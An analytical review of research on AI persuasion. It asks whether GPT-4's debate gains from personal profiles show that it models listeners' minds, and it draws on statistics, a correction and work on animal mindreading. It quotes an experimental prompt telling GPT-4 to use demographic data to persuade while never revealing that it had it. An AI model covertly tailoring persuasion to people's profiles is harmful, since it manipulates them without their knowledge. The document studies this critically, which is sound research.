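# Does personalized AI persuasion depend on modeling the individual listener's mind?

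## The question and the argument behind it

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment in which GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI, debated people. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when its prompt included its opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

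None of the six facts is an opinion on the topic under debate, though political affiliation comes close to one. The result therefore leaves open what the model did with them. It may have worked out what each opponent was likely to believe and care about. It may have relied on what is typical of people of that age or party. Or its arguments may have been good ones to put to almost anybody, in which case the facts mattered little. The same uncertainty hangs over any experiment in which a persuader, the party trying to change a view, gets information about a listener, the party whose view is at stake. (Many papers call the listener the "target" or the "opponent".)

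### Mindreading

Mindreading means attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone, and using those attributions to explain, predict or influence what that person does. Psychologists more often call it theory of mind. Some writers avoid that name because it seems to suggest that people understand one another by theorizing, as the philosopher Spaulding explains in *What is Mindreading?* A competing account holds that people do it by simulation, roughly by imagining themselves in the other person's place.

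The standard example is the false-belief task, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett conceived in 1978 and the psychologists Wimmer and Perner turned into an experiment in 1983. A child watches a puppet called Sally put a toy in a basket and leave. A second puppet, Ann, then moves the toy to a cupboard. When Sally comes back, the experimenter checks that the child remembers all this and knows where the toy is now, and then asks where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, which requires the child to separate what she knows from what Sally thinks. Sally's belief has to be false because a child could answer a question about a true belief just by pointing to the toy. Most children under four fail and most older children pass, although children with autism often do not.

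Psychologists and philosophers have usually taken passing the task as sufficient evidence that a child has the concept of belief. Failing is weaker evidence that the child lacks it, since the task also requires language and self-control. But Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a child could pass by using a rule of thumb, that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to Sally. They therefore distinguish causal theory of mind, which represents mental states as causes of behavior, from associative theory of mind, which consists of learned links between cues and behavior. Successful persuasion is ambiguous in the same way, because a simple rule may produce it too.

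### Profiles, stereotypes and beliefs

Suppose a campaign group wants to win over Ruth, who opposes a carbon tax (a charge on fuels based on how much carbon dioxide they release). The group could send her the same message it sends everyone, arguing that the tax cuts emissions more cheaply than regulation would. This is generic persuasion, because the group chooses the message without considering who the listener is.

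Personalization means giving the persuader information about Ruth, called her profile, so that it can fit the message to her. Suppose her profile lists her as 58 years old, Republican and employed full time. A persuader might associate "Republican" with distrust of government programs and tell Ruth that a carbon tax lets businesses find their own way to cut emissions, with no new agency to supervise them. This is demographic stereotyping, which means choosing a message based on what is typical of the listener's group. The term is neutral here. The generalization may be accurate about Republicans, and even friendly, but still be wrong about Ruth, who may want stricter government supervision.

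Now suppose the profile also includes a survey response in which Ruth accepts that the climate is warming but expects the government to waste the money. This is belief-level information, which concerns what the listener thinks or values on the matter. The obvious reply is a plan to return all the revenue to households in equal payments. But a persuader that knew only Ruth's party might have chosen the same reply, and so might one that knew nothing about her, if refunds appeal to most people. We therefore can't tell from the message alone how the persuader arrived at it.

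Experimenters can learn more by giving the persuader a false profile, such as one describing Ruth as a 24-year-old Democrat. If the resulting message moves Ruth as far as one written from her real profile, the profile's content made no difference. Personalization can help only where there is effect heterogeneity, which is variation in how far the same message moves different people. Salvi and colleagues note that earlier researchers have disputed how much of it there is. For personalization to help, the best argument must also differ from person to person. If the refund argument moves Ruth by ten points and her neighbor by two, but is the best available argument for both, a persuader gains nothing by knowing which of them it is addressing.

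### Measuring persuasion

In the usual design, listeners rate their agreement with a statement before and after meeting the persuader. Salvi and colleagues used a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Some persuaders argued for the statement and others against it. To make a rise always mean movement toward the persuader's position, the researchers subtracted the score from 6 when the persuader argued against the statement, so that a 2 became a 4.

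A before-and-after difference can mislead without a control group, because people's answers can also shift when they have second thoughts or guess what the researcher hopes to see. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage-point scale. It measures persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between people whom a language model tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If both groups start at an average of 40, and the first ends at 50 while the control group ends at 42, the effect is 8 percentage points, not 10.

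Percentage points and percentages are easy to confuse. In the same experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further than a 200-word message from the same model, which made the conversation 41% more persuasive. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds much larger, and headlines usually use it.

Salvi and colleagues report odds instead. On a five-answer scale, the step from "disagree" to "neutral" need not be the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", so averaging the scores can distort the result. Odds avoid this problem by comparing the number of people on either side of a cutoff. If 40 of 100 listeners agree with persuader A's side after meeting A, the odds of agreement are 40/60, or about 0.67. If 55 of another 100 agree after meeting persuader B, the odds are 55/45, or about 1.22. The odds ratio is 1.22/0.67, or about 1.83, so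 a paper could report that B raised the odds of agreement by 83%, even though the share of listeners who agreed rose by only 15 percentage points.

An odds ratio of 1.83 can also be read as a comparison between pairs of listeners. If we draw one listener at random from each group and keep only the pairs in which exactly one agreed, the one who agreed is B's listener in about 65% of those pairs (1.83 divided by 2.83). The statistical model in the debate experiment extends this kind of comparison to every cutoff on the scale (above 1, above 2, and so on) and takes each listener's earlier rating into account.

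Any such ratio also depends on its baseline. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the debate experiment as showing that personalization raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2% over a persuader without personal data. But the figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it. Because the kind of persuader also differs, the figure cannot measure how much the personal data added.

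Researchers can also measure other outcomes, and the results do not always match. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) distinguishes how persuasive people find a message from how much their attitudes change. It cites conversations about charity in which a model's emotional language and apparent personality changed listeners' trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they gave. The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants after a month, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

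### The argument in four steps

The route from a persuasive gain to a claim about mindreading runs as follows.

1. Personal information makes AI more persuasive.
2. The gain comes from fitting the message to the content of that information.
3. Such fitting requires attributing beliefs and values to the individual listener.
4. So the gain shows that the model reads the listener's mind.

The opening premise may be false, or true only to a trivial degree, because a capable model does about as well without a profile. The literature is divided on the importance of personalization, although *Successive Training Stages* says there is a consensus that it matters. *Sensed but Not Told* contrasts the GPT-4 result with large studies that found personalization had little advantage over strong generic prompts, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate its average gain at 0.43 percentage points.

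Even if personalized messages do persuade better, the content of the profile may not be the reason. The alternative to the second premise is that asking a model to tailor a message makes it write better arguments in general, or that listeners respond to the mere appearance of tailoring. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals fitted to a false profile consistently did worse than generic ones, so content made some difference. Appeals fitted to the correct profile beat generic ones in only one of two studies. The harm from a bad fit may therefore be more reliable than the benefit from a good one.

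The third premise has the most intuitive support. Moore and colleagues give the example of persuading someone to adopt a vegan diet, where it might help to know whether the person values animal welfare, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* makes the stronger claim that to persuade, a speaker has to understand how mental states influence behavior and how language can alter them. But the persuader might instead match messages to groups, having learned which arguments persuade which kinds of people, and never represent what this listener thinks. It is hard to say whether that would be an alternative to mindreading. Spaulding holds that sorting people into groups is not itself mindreading, but that some stereotypes attribute mental states. "Republicans distrust new taxes" is a stereotype that does.

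The rival to this conclusion is that the model succeeded in one of the many ways of persuading people that don't require attributing mental states to them. Moore and colleagues list using memorized arguments, applying classical rhetorical techniques and supplying facts the listener had not heard. The argument depends heavily on the word "requires" in the third premise. The conclusion follows from the premises if fitting a message to a person requires mindreading, but the vegan example suggests that mindreading only helps. In that case, the gain is evidence to weigh against other explanations, and a model could show the whole gain without attributing beliefs to anyone.

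### Why the answer matters

Researchers want to know what language models understand about people, but the usual tests are weak. Moore and colleagues describe most of them as questions about stories in which the model plays no part. Models have answered written versions of the false-belief task correctly, then become inconsistent when researchers changed the wording slightly. Persuasion looks like a better test because the persuader has to interact with someone, and developmental psychologists already use persuasion tasks to study how children understand minds. If the four-step argument holds, every experiment on personalized persuasion is also a test of mindreading. If it fails, a high persuasion score is weak evidence of social understanding, and a poor score on a mindreading test doesn't show that a model lacks influence.

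The answer also bears on whether withholding personal data would limit that influence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model which understands a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could craft maximally persuasive content. How well withholding such information would work depends on what makes the model persuasive. If the model generalizes from age and party, removing those facts removes the gain from personalization, unless the model infers them from something else. Salvi and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can infer personal attributes from posts, pictures and "likes". If the model infers what an individual believes, it may be able to do so from the conversation itself, so an empty profile would protect the listener less than it seems to. If the persuasion is generic, withholding personal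 data would do little to reduce it. Limits would then have to apply to how developers train models and how users instruct them, which in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and 27% respectively.

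## The debate experiment that gave GPT-4 personal data

Salvi and colleagues ran 600 debates between December 2023 and April 2024. They recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Half of the debates were between a person and GPT-4, and the other half were between two people.

The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 3 design, giving 12 conditions with 50 debates in each. The opponent was either a person or GPT-4, and either did or did not see the six facts in the listener's profile. The topic came from one of three groups, which the researchers had formed according to how strongly people tended to feel about each topic.

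### How a debate went

A participant first filled in a survey asking for the six facts. Every five minutes the software matched everyone who had finished the survey with an opponent and drew a topic at random, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In the first minute the participant rated the proposition from 1 to 5 and said how much they had thought about it before. They learned only afterwards which side they had to argue, which the software had also picked at random. They had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to answer the opponent's opening and three to write a conclusion. After the debate they rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent had been a human or an AI, and the researchers then told them the answer.

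To choose the topics, the researchers asked 60 people in the United States to rate 60 propositions. They dropped the 10 that drew the most one-sided opinions and the 20 that seemed hardest to debate, then sorted the remaining 30 by how far the raters' answers were from the neutral midpoint.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) included the full prompts in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the article with 820 participants, released while they were still collecting data. They told GPT-4 to pretend to be in an online debate, to argue its side in one or two sentences at each stage, and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. For the rebuttal and the conclusion, the prompt included what the opponent had just written.

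When GPT-4 had a profile, its prompt listed the six facts and marked political orientation as "important!". Its instructions were to "astutely use this information to craft arguments that are more likely to persuade" and never to mention any of the facts or that it had them.

### The results

The main analysis covers 750 listeners. Debates between two people without profiles contribute 300, because each person was the other's listener. Debates in which one person had the other's profile contribute 150, because the researchers counted only the person profiled. The two GPT-4 groups contribute 150 each. The table shows how the odds of a higher final rating (one closer to the persuader's side) differ between these groups. The last row contains a corrected figure.

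| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with profile against human without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without profile against human without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with profile against human without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 with profile against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 0.07 |

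P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Only GPT-4 with a profile differed significantly from the human baseline.

An 81.2% increase in the odds is an odds ratio of 1.812, and dividing 1.812 by 2.812 gives 0.644. This is the source of the article's other well-known figure, that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. As the abstract makes clear, that figure leaves out ties. Two listeners will often end on the same answer because there are only five to choose from. If 40 of 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would do better in about 39 and the human in about 21.

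The researchers also ran a simpler analysis that treats the ratings as ordinary numbers. In it, GPT-4 with a profile had an advantage of 0.36 points on the five-point scale over a human without one, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. Part of that advantage came from listeners moving away from the human's side. In the 2024 data, Salvi and colleagues found that listeners who debated a person without a profile moved away from their opponent by 0.22 points on average, while listeners who debated GPT-4 with a profile moved towards it by 0.14. Listeners in the other two groups also moved away from their opponents on average. The researchers suspect that people partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote their own case before they read the other side's. GPT-4's listeners also wrote their case first, so the model may have had to overcome this effect to move them towards its side. The experiment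 had no group without a debate, so it can't separate the effect of the opponent's arguments from the effect of the listener's own.

The result also varied by topic. In the group of topics with the strongest opinions, the advantage of GPT-4 with a profile was +64.2% and no longer significant, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. This is weak evidence that strong opinions resist personalized arguments, because each group contains only a third of the data and the grouping is doubtful. It put abortion and the death penalty among the topics with the weakest opinions and school uniforms among those with the strongest. In the 2024 data, it also correlated very poorly with how strongly the debaters themselves felt.

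### What the personal data added

To test the first step of the argument about mindreading, we can compare GPT-4 with a profile to GPT-4 without one. The 81.2% figure can't settle that step, because it comes from comparing two conditions that differ in both the persuader and whether the persuader had a profile.

In the originally published article, the researchers reported that comparison as significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this conclusion in *Author Correction* in September 2026 because they had made a calculation error, and the correct P is 0.07. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219, from the other rows of the table, gives an estimate of about 1.49. The researchers now write that the comparison alone cannot conclusively establish an advantage from personalization, and they attribute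 the uncertainty to the small groups.

The difference between 0.04 and 0.07 is small, and the best estimate is still that personal data raised the odds by about half. The interval, which is more informative, runs from a slight decrease in the odds to more than a doubling, so the results are consistent with either no effect or a large effect. Much larger experiments have since found an average gain from personalization close to zero.

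The rest of the table doesn't establish that the profile made GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4 beat humans when it had a profile and didn't clearly beat them when it lacked one, but two results can fall on either side of the 0.05 significance threshold without differing significantly from each other. The estimate for GPT-4 without a profile is also positive, and its interval reaches +77.3%, close to the estimate of +81.2% for GPT-4 with a profile.

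The researchers also claim, in the corrected article as well as the original, that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the profile) depends on another (who is using it). Testing it requires comparing GPT-4's gain from a profile with humans' gain. The study's statistical model gives each group its own coefficient, measured against humans without profiles, and has no interaction term. The original plan could not have supported the test, because the preregistration listed humans with profiles only as an extra group that the researchers might add if resources allowed.

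The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much more a profile helped GPT-4 than humans. A profile multiplied the odds by 1.49 for GPT-4 and by 0.84 for humans, a ratio of about 1.8. Calculating from the published intervals, and treating the two comparisons as independent, gives a range of about 1.0 to 3.1 for that ratio and a P of about 0.05. The claim may well be true, but the evidence for it is borderline. Nearly a third of the estimated difference (on the model's logarithmic scale) comes from humans doing worse with a profile, and that decline was far from significant.

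The 48.7% is also hard to attribute to personal data alone because the prompts gave GPT-4 different instructions. The basic prompt instructed it to argue for its side. The part that supplied the profile added an instruction to make its arguments more likely to convince the opponent. Some of the gain, if there was one, could have come from that instruction. Giving one group the same instruction with an incorrect profile would have helped to separate the two effects. The human debaters, by contrast, all knew that they were supposed to be as persuasive as possible.

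### How the figures changed in retelling

Many people learned of these results through summaries that altered them. Gizmodo's *AI Gets a Lot Better at Debating* described GPT-4 with personal information as "64.4% more persuasive" than humans, misreporting the share of comparisons GPT-4 won as the amount by which it was more persuasive. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* says 64% of the time but doesn't mention that the figure excludes ties. Salvi himself also left this out in PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, which quotes him calling the result "a landslide".

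The 81.7% increase in odds from 2024 has also been misreported. The Decoder's *A personalized chatbot is more likely to change your mind* presents it as an increase in listeners' agreement. Agreement rose by far less, as the difference of 0.36 points shows.

Similar errors to those in the journalists' summaries have entered the research literature. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, which credits the 81.2% to personalization, also gives the 64.4% as GPT-4's "success rate". Later it describes the 81.2% as an increase in the probability of persuasion. That cannot be right in general, because if 60 of 100 listeners would have agreed with a human persuader, an 81.2% increase would mean that 109 of 100 agreed with GPT-4. Raising the odds by 81.2% takes the 60 to about 73.

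The misreading affected how many people that paper's researchers decided to recruit. They converted the odds ratio of 1.812 into a standardized difference of 0.33 (a difference between group averages, divided by how much individuals vary) and used it as the expected effect, which gave a sample of about 731. The conversion is standard. But they describe the figure as the effect of personalization, and if they wanted that effect, they should have started from 1.49. That converts to about 0.22, and detecting an effect of that size takes more than twice as many people.

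Their own experiment is also a reason for caution about the original result. In it, 835 participants read texts on ten topics, chosen because opinions on them had changed most in the debates. GPT-4 wrote one set of texts, tailored to each reader's profile. Those texts changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did (standardized difference −0.01). This is not a replication, because participants read texts instead of debating. But it suggests that GPT-4 and a profile are not enough by themselves to persuade people, and that persuasion in the debates may have depended on the exchange.

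### What GPT-4 did with the profiles

If GPT-4 did fit its arguments to its listeners, the debates might show how. Salvi and colleagues first looked at style, using a program that counts words in categories such as first-person pronouns, negative emotion and analytical language, and measuring how easy the texts were to read. GPT-4's style differed clearly from that of people, who wrote longer and simpler texts, told more stories and more often expressed support or pointed to what they had in common with their opponent. GPT-4 wrote more analytically and relied on logic and facts. Some of these differences follow from the prompt, which limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two. But GPT-4's style was nearly the same with and without a profile.

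The researchers suggest that personalization instead changed which issues GPT-4 brought up. Word counts would largely miss this, because two arguments can be equally analytical and equally hard to read yet appeal to quite different concerns. But this is a hypothesis, and they call the process behind it "still a very open question". They were also trying to explain a difference they then believed was significant.

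Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* describes two debates that fit the suggestion. In both, GPT-4 argued that the government should pay every citizen a basic income. It argued to a middle-aged white Republican man that the payments would boost economic growth and leave people free to invest in skills and businesses. It presented the payments to a middle-aged Black Democratic woman as a safety net that would promote economic justice and individual freedom.

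The change of emphasis follows a familiar political pattern, in which growth and enterprise appeal to the right, while security and justice appeal to the left, and the prompt had singled out political orientation. But the two listeners also differed in gender and ethnicity, so we can't tell from these examples which fact GPT-4 used. Freedom came up in both debates, which suggests that part of the case was the same for everyone.

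Both arguments rely only on what is typical of the listener's group. The Republican might have opposed a basic income because he expected it to raise prices, or because he thought people would stop working. Those objections need different answers, and a persuader that had worked out which one he held would have had reason to address it. The argument about growth and investment shows only that GPT-4 picked something Republicans tend to like. GPT-4 might even have chosen it without a profile, as with the refund argument for Ruth.

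Other researchers could check that last possibility, since the full set of debates is public. They would have to compare what GPT-4 argued with and without a profile on the same side of the same topic. But there are few debates on any one topic. For example, GPT-4 debated basic income only five times without a profile, and those five debates cover both sides. A useful comparison would require pooling all 30 topics and finding a way to classify the arguments.

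In the 2024 data, political affiliation was the only one of the six facts in the profile that significantly predicted how listeners responded. Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of ending up closer to their opponent's side, with an interval from 6% to 141%. This pattern would help a campaign decide whom to approach, but not what to say to them.

### Limits of the debate format

The experimental setup favored GPT-4 over the human debaters. Humans who received a profile had four minutes to read it, decide how to use it and write an opening argument, which the researchers acknowledge may have held them back. Their result is therefore weak evidence that people can't use such information. The debaters were also ordinary participants earning about $3 each. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues point out in *This House Debates AI* that most research on AI persuasion has either tested single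 exchanges or used weak human opponents. They instead matched a different model, Llama 3.1 405B, against 20 experienced debaters.

People may also argue badly for a position they don't hold, and random assignment often gave them such a position. Salvi and colleagues checked this by keeping only the debates in which the persuader argued for what they already believed. GPT-4 with a profile still had an advantage of +122.8%, although the smaller sample gave an interval from 6.2% to 367.3%. Weak conviction among the human persuaders probably doesn't explain the result.

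About three-quarters of the listeners who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI, while those who debated people guessed no better than chance. Listeners who thought their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of moving towards its position. They may have found it easier to concede to an AI, or they may have taken good arguments as a sign that their opponent was one. When the researchers added these guesses to their statistical model, the 81.2% figure fell only to 70.2%.

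Other limits bear directly on whether GPT-4 was modeling its listeners' minds. The profile contained no opinions, and the prompts also left out the rating that the listener had given in the first minute. GPT-4 therefore did not know whether the listener strongly disagreed with the side it was arguing, had no view or already agreed. Because the software assigned sides without regard to people's opinions, a listener who favored school uniforms might have to argue against them while GPT-4 argued in favor.

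In an ordinary conversation, a persuader who knows little about a listener can learn more from what the listener says. In this experiment, what participants wrote was an unreliable guide to their beliefs. Someone the software had told to argue against school uniforms would write about cost or self-expression whether or not those things mattered to them. A persuader that took those words as sincere would often have misjudged the listener's beliefs. The rebuttal prompt asked GPT-4 to answer the participant's arguments, which it could do by understanding them, without any view about what the participant believed.

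## Inference about an individual, generalization from a group, and generic appeal

The debate experiment could not show how GPT-4 chose its arguments, partly because the profiles contained no opinions. To design an experiment that could, we need to state exactly what a persuader would do under each explanation and how much it would gain.

### Three policies and what they are worth

Let *m* be a message, *t* a listener's beliefs and values on the matter, and *d* the listener's group. E(*m*, *t*) is the opinion change, in percentage points, that *m* produces in a listener with beliefs and values *t*. A policy is a rule for choosing *m*, and V is the average opinion change it produces.

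- Under the generic policy, the persuader sends everyone the message with the best average effect in the whole population: V(generic) = max over *m* of [average of E(*m*, *t*)].
- Under the group policy, the persuader sends each group the message with the best average effect in that group: V(group) = average over *d* of {max over *m* of [average of E(*m*, *t*) given *d*]}.
- Under the individual policy, the persuader sends each listener the message that works best on someone with that listener's beliefs: V(individual) = average over *t* of [max over *m* of E(*m*, *t*)].

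The gain from knowing the group is V(group) − V(generic), and the further gain from knowing the individual is V(individual) − V(group). Neither gain can be negative, because a persuader that knows the true effects can always ignore extra information.

Suppose the carbon tax campaign has two messages. Message A is that the tax is the cheapest way to cut emissions, and message B is that it protects forests and wildlife. A moves cost-minded listeners by 10 points and nature-minded listeners by 2, and B does the reverse. Half the population is over 50. Cost-minded people make up 80% of the older half and 40% of the younger half, so they are 60% of the whole.

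A generic persuader sends everyone A, which moves people by 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points on average. (B would move them by 5.2.) A persuader that targets by age group sends A to the older half, who move by 8.4 points on average, and B to the younger half, who move by 6.8, for an overall average of 7.6. A persuader that targets by each listener's values always sends the right message and moves everyone by 10. Targeting by age therefore adds 0.8 points, and targeting by individual values adds another 2.4.

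Now suppose that the less suitable message moves people by 8 points instead of 2.

| Policy | Listeners who get the less suitable message | Average change if that message moves them by 2 | Average change if it moves them by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 40% | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| Group | 30% | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| Individual | 0% | 10 | 10 |

The persuader knows just as much about its listeners as before, but knowing their age now adds 0.2 points and knowing the individual adds another 0.6. In both cases, the shortfall from 10 is the share of listeners who get the less suitable message, multiplied by the difference in effect between the two messages. When people respond alike, that difference is small, so knowing who they are adds little. Knowing their age would add nothing if the two halves were 65% and 55% cost-minded, since A would then be the better message for both. Only experiments can measure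 how much real listeners differ.

These figures are also upper limits, because real persuaders have to guess. A persuader that guesses each listener's values and is right 65% of the time averages 7.2 points, less than the 7.6 it could get by using age alone. It has to be right more than 70% of the time to do better than it would with age. So a small measured gain from personalization, such as the 0.43 percentage points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated, has at least two possible explanations. People may respond alike, or the persuader may have made poor use of what it knew.

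### The same messages from different processes

A persuader that achieves the 7.6 points may be using a two-row table that matches older people with A and younger people with B. Or it may infer that younger people mostly care about nature, work out that people who care about nature will respond to B, and send younger people B for that reason. The second persuader weights the effect of each message on each kind of listener by how common that kind is in the group. This gives the average of E(*m*, *t*) given *d*, the same quantity that the group policy maximizes. Both persuaders send the same messages to the same people, so a larger sample would not help tell them apart.

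The individual policy leaves the same uncertainty. A persuader that sends Ruth the refund plan after reading that she expects waste may have inferred what would reassure her, or it may have learned to pair refund plans with the word "waste". We therefore have to ask what information about the listener the persuader uses, and whether it represents the listener's beliefs when it uses that information to choose a message. We can answer only the first question from a high score under the individual policy.

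### The dispute over chimpanzees

Comparative psychologists have faced the question about representation since 1978, when Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, an experimenter hid food between a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one, then gave the subordinate a head start. The subordinate was more likely to go for the food if the dominant had not watched the experimenter hide it, so it seems to have worked out what the dominant knew.

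Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that a subordinate chimpanzee would make the same choices by following a rule about behavior, which is to leave food alone if a dominant was facing it when the food was hidden. To attribute seeing to the dominant, the subordinate must notice which way the dominant is facing, and it can predict what the dominant will do from that observation alone. Better controls don't help, because each one relies on a new observable difference and so allows a new rule.

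The philosopher Robert Lurz turned this objection into a general procedure, which Buckner describes in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*. Given any explanation on which an animal attributes a mental state, we identify the observable cues the animal would need for the attribution, then suppose that it predicts behavior directly from those cues. According to a review of his book *Mindreading Animals*, Lurz holds that this procedure works against all the existing types of experiment on apes, monkeys, dolphins and corvids. It also works on GPT-4. If we explain an argument about free enterprise by saying that GPT-4 attributed distrust of government to a Republican, we can drop the attribution and link "Republican" directly to the argument.

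Povinelli and Vonk proposed a test to avoid this problem. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets, a red one that leaves her in darkness and a blue one that she can see through. She then begs for food from two people wearing the buckets. She has never seen how anyone behaves in either bucket, so if she prefers the person in the blue one, she must be drawing on her own experience of seeing. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, replies that this test is open to the same criticism. The chimpanzee might have learned only that red buckets block a line of sight, and then applied a rule she already had about animals whose line of sight is blocked.

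*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, by Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, reports a test of this type with 47 apes. Some apes encountered a barrier that they could see through at close range, and others an opaque one that looked identical from a distance. All then watched the same video, in which a man saw an object go into one of two boxes and hid behind the barrier while another character took the object away. When he came back, only the apes familiar with the opaque barrier looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object. This difference appeared in total looking time (P = 0.033) but not in which box the apes looked at first (P = 0.46). The researchers concede that a more complicated rule about lines of sight could still explain the result.

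Lurz's own proposal relies on an illusion. A subordinate learns that a red screen makes yellow things look orange and that its rival ignores orange bananas, which are fake. If the subordinate understands how things look to others, it should take a yellow banana that the rival can see only through the red screen. Buckner uses Lurz's own method to object that the subordinate could treat "yellow behind red" and "orange in the open" as equivalent situations, because both seem to offer the same opportunities for action.

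Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, explains why these attempts to escape the problem keep failing. Mindreaders have to infer mental states from something observable. Anyone who knows that a situation produces a belief, and that the belief produces an action, also knows that the situation leads to the action. So a behavior rule linking the situation to the action is available for every successful mindreader, including Ruth's closest friends. Halina identifies this as a version of the philosopher Carl Hempel's theoretician's dilemma, which says that if a theory uses unobservable things to connect observations, we can always replace it with a law that connects the observations directly. Scientists don't usually give up on unobservable things for that reason.

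She proposes looking at many experiments together instead. Chimpanzees treat closed eyes, a turned back and an opaque barrier alike, and in all three cases the other animal can't see. She adds that skeptics usually propose a behavior rule only after they know the result, so the rule predicts nothing new.

*Animal Mindreading* (2014) recommends suspending judgment on whether animals read minds until a test overcomes Povinelli's problem, and argues that the objections to behavior rules apply equally to mindreading. Townrow and Krupenye recently reported that bonobos point to hidden food more often when a human doesn't know where it is. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replied that the bonobos might have learned during training when pointing was unnecessary, and that a proper test must be new to the animal.

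Halina's argument seems right about single experiments, and it means that no amount of persuasive success will exclude the possibility that a model is following a rule. But one of her complaints about the skeptics doesn't apply to persuasion, because we can write down the table that assigns a message to each group before the experiment starts, and its predictions could turn out false. Tauzin's requirement is harder to meet for a language model than for a bonobo, because researchers can rarely be sure that nothing like their test appeared in the model's training text.

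Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either. *Snipping or Editing?* gives the usual argument for behavior rules, that they need one fewer step between what an animal observes and what it does. But when there are many cues and many arguments, adding a belief between them can reduce the number of links. Linking 20 cues directly to 15 arguments takes 300 links, while linking the cues to one belief and that belief to the arguments takes only 35. However, a large language model may have enough capacity to store all 300 links.

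### Tests that separate the routes

Researchers can still design experiments in which the three policies lead to different results.

| Test | Generic policy | Group policy | Individual policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners untypical of their group | Same message as everyone else | Message that suits the group | Message that suits the listener |
| False profile | No change | Message follows the false group | Message follows the false beliefs, unless the listener corrects them |
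| Beliefs the persuader must ask for | No useful questions | Questions about group, at most | Questions about beliefs, then a message that fits the answers |
| Surprising reply | Next argument on a fixed list | Next-best argument for the group | Argument that fits what the reply revealed |
| Changing the model's internal states | No effect from changing its record of the listener | Message changes with the recorded group | Message changes with the recorded beliefs |

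In the carbon tax example, older nature-minded people get message A under both the generic and the group policy, so testing only them can't distinguish those two policies. Younger cost-minded people get A under the generic and individual policies and B under the group policy. Testing both kinds of listener distinguishes all three policies, provided that the persuader has some way of learning their values. It would still be unclear where a group ends, because "Republicans who expect the government to waste money" is also a group, and a table with enough rows would handle Ruth correctly.

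Choosing a measure is also difficult. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models demographic profiles of 1,000 real people and had the models answer 55 World Values Survey questions that those people had answered. For five of the models, the profile brought the answers closer to the person's own. But in 80.8% of cases, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's own answers were. Answers from another member of the group were closer in about 50% of cases. The researchers conclude that the models stereotype people instead of modeling them.

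The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A demographic profile doesn't show how someone differs from their group, so even a perfect predictor would stay close to the group's typical answers. When the researchers replaced the profile with a simulated conversation, GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32.4%, but its answers also matched the real person less well than they had with no information. The simulated user was also based on the demographic profile. To show that it can follow an individual, a model needs information about how that person differs from the group, and its answers have to move towards the person as well as away from the average.

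If false profiles give the persuader the wrong age group for every listener in the carbon tax example, the group policy yields 4.4 points, which is 2.4 below the generic result. The correct age adds 0.8 points to the generic result, so the harm is easier to detect than the benefit. This could help explain why false profiles did harm more consistently than correct ones helped in the donation experiments. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* also suggests that readers may find an appeal less relevant when it seems to address someone else. A drop in persuasion could therefore come from a poorly chosen argument or from a reader who noticed the mismatch. If persuasion doesn't drop, the persuader may have ignored the profile or written different messages that worked equally well. Researchers should compare the messages as well as their effects.

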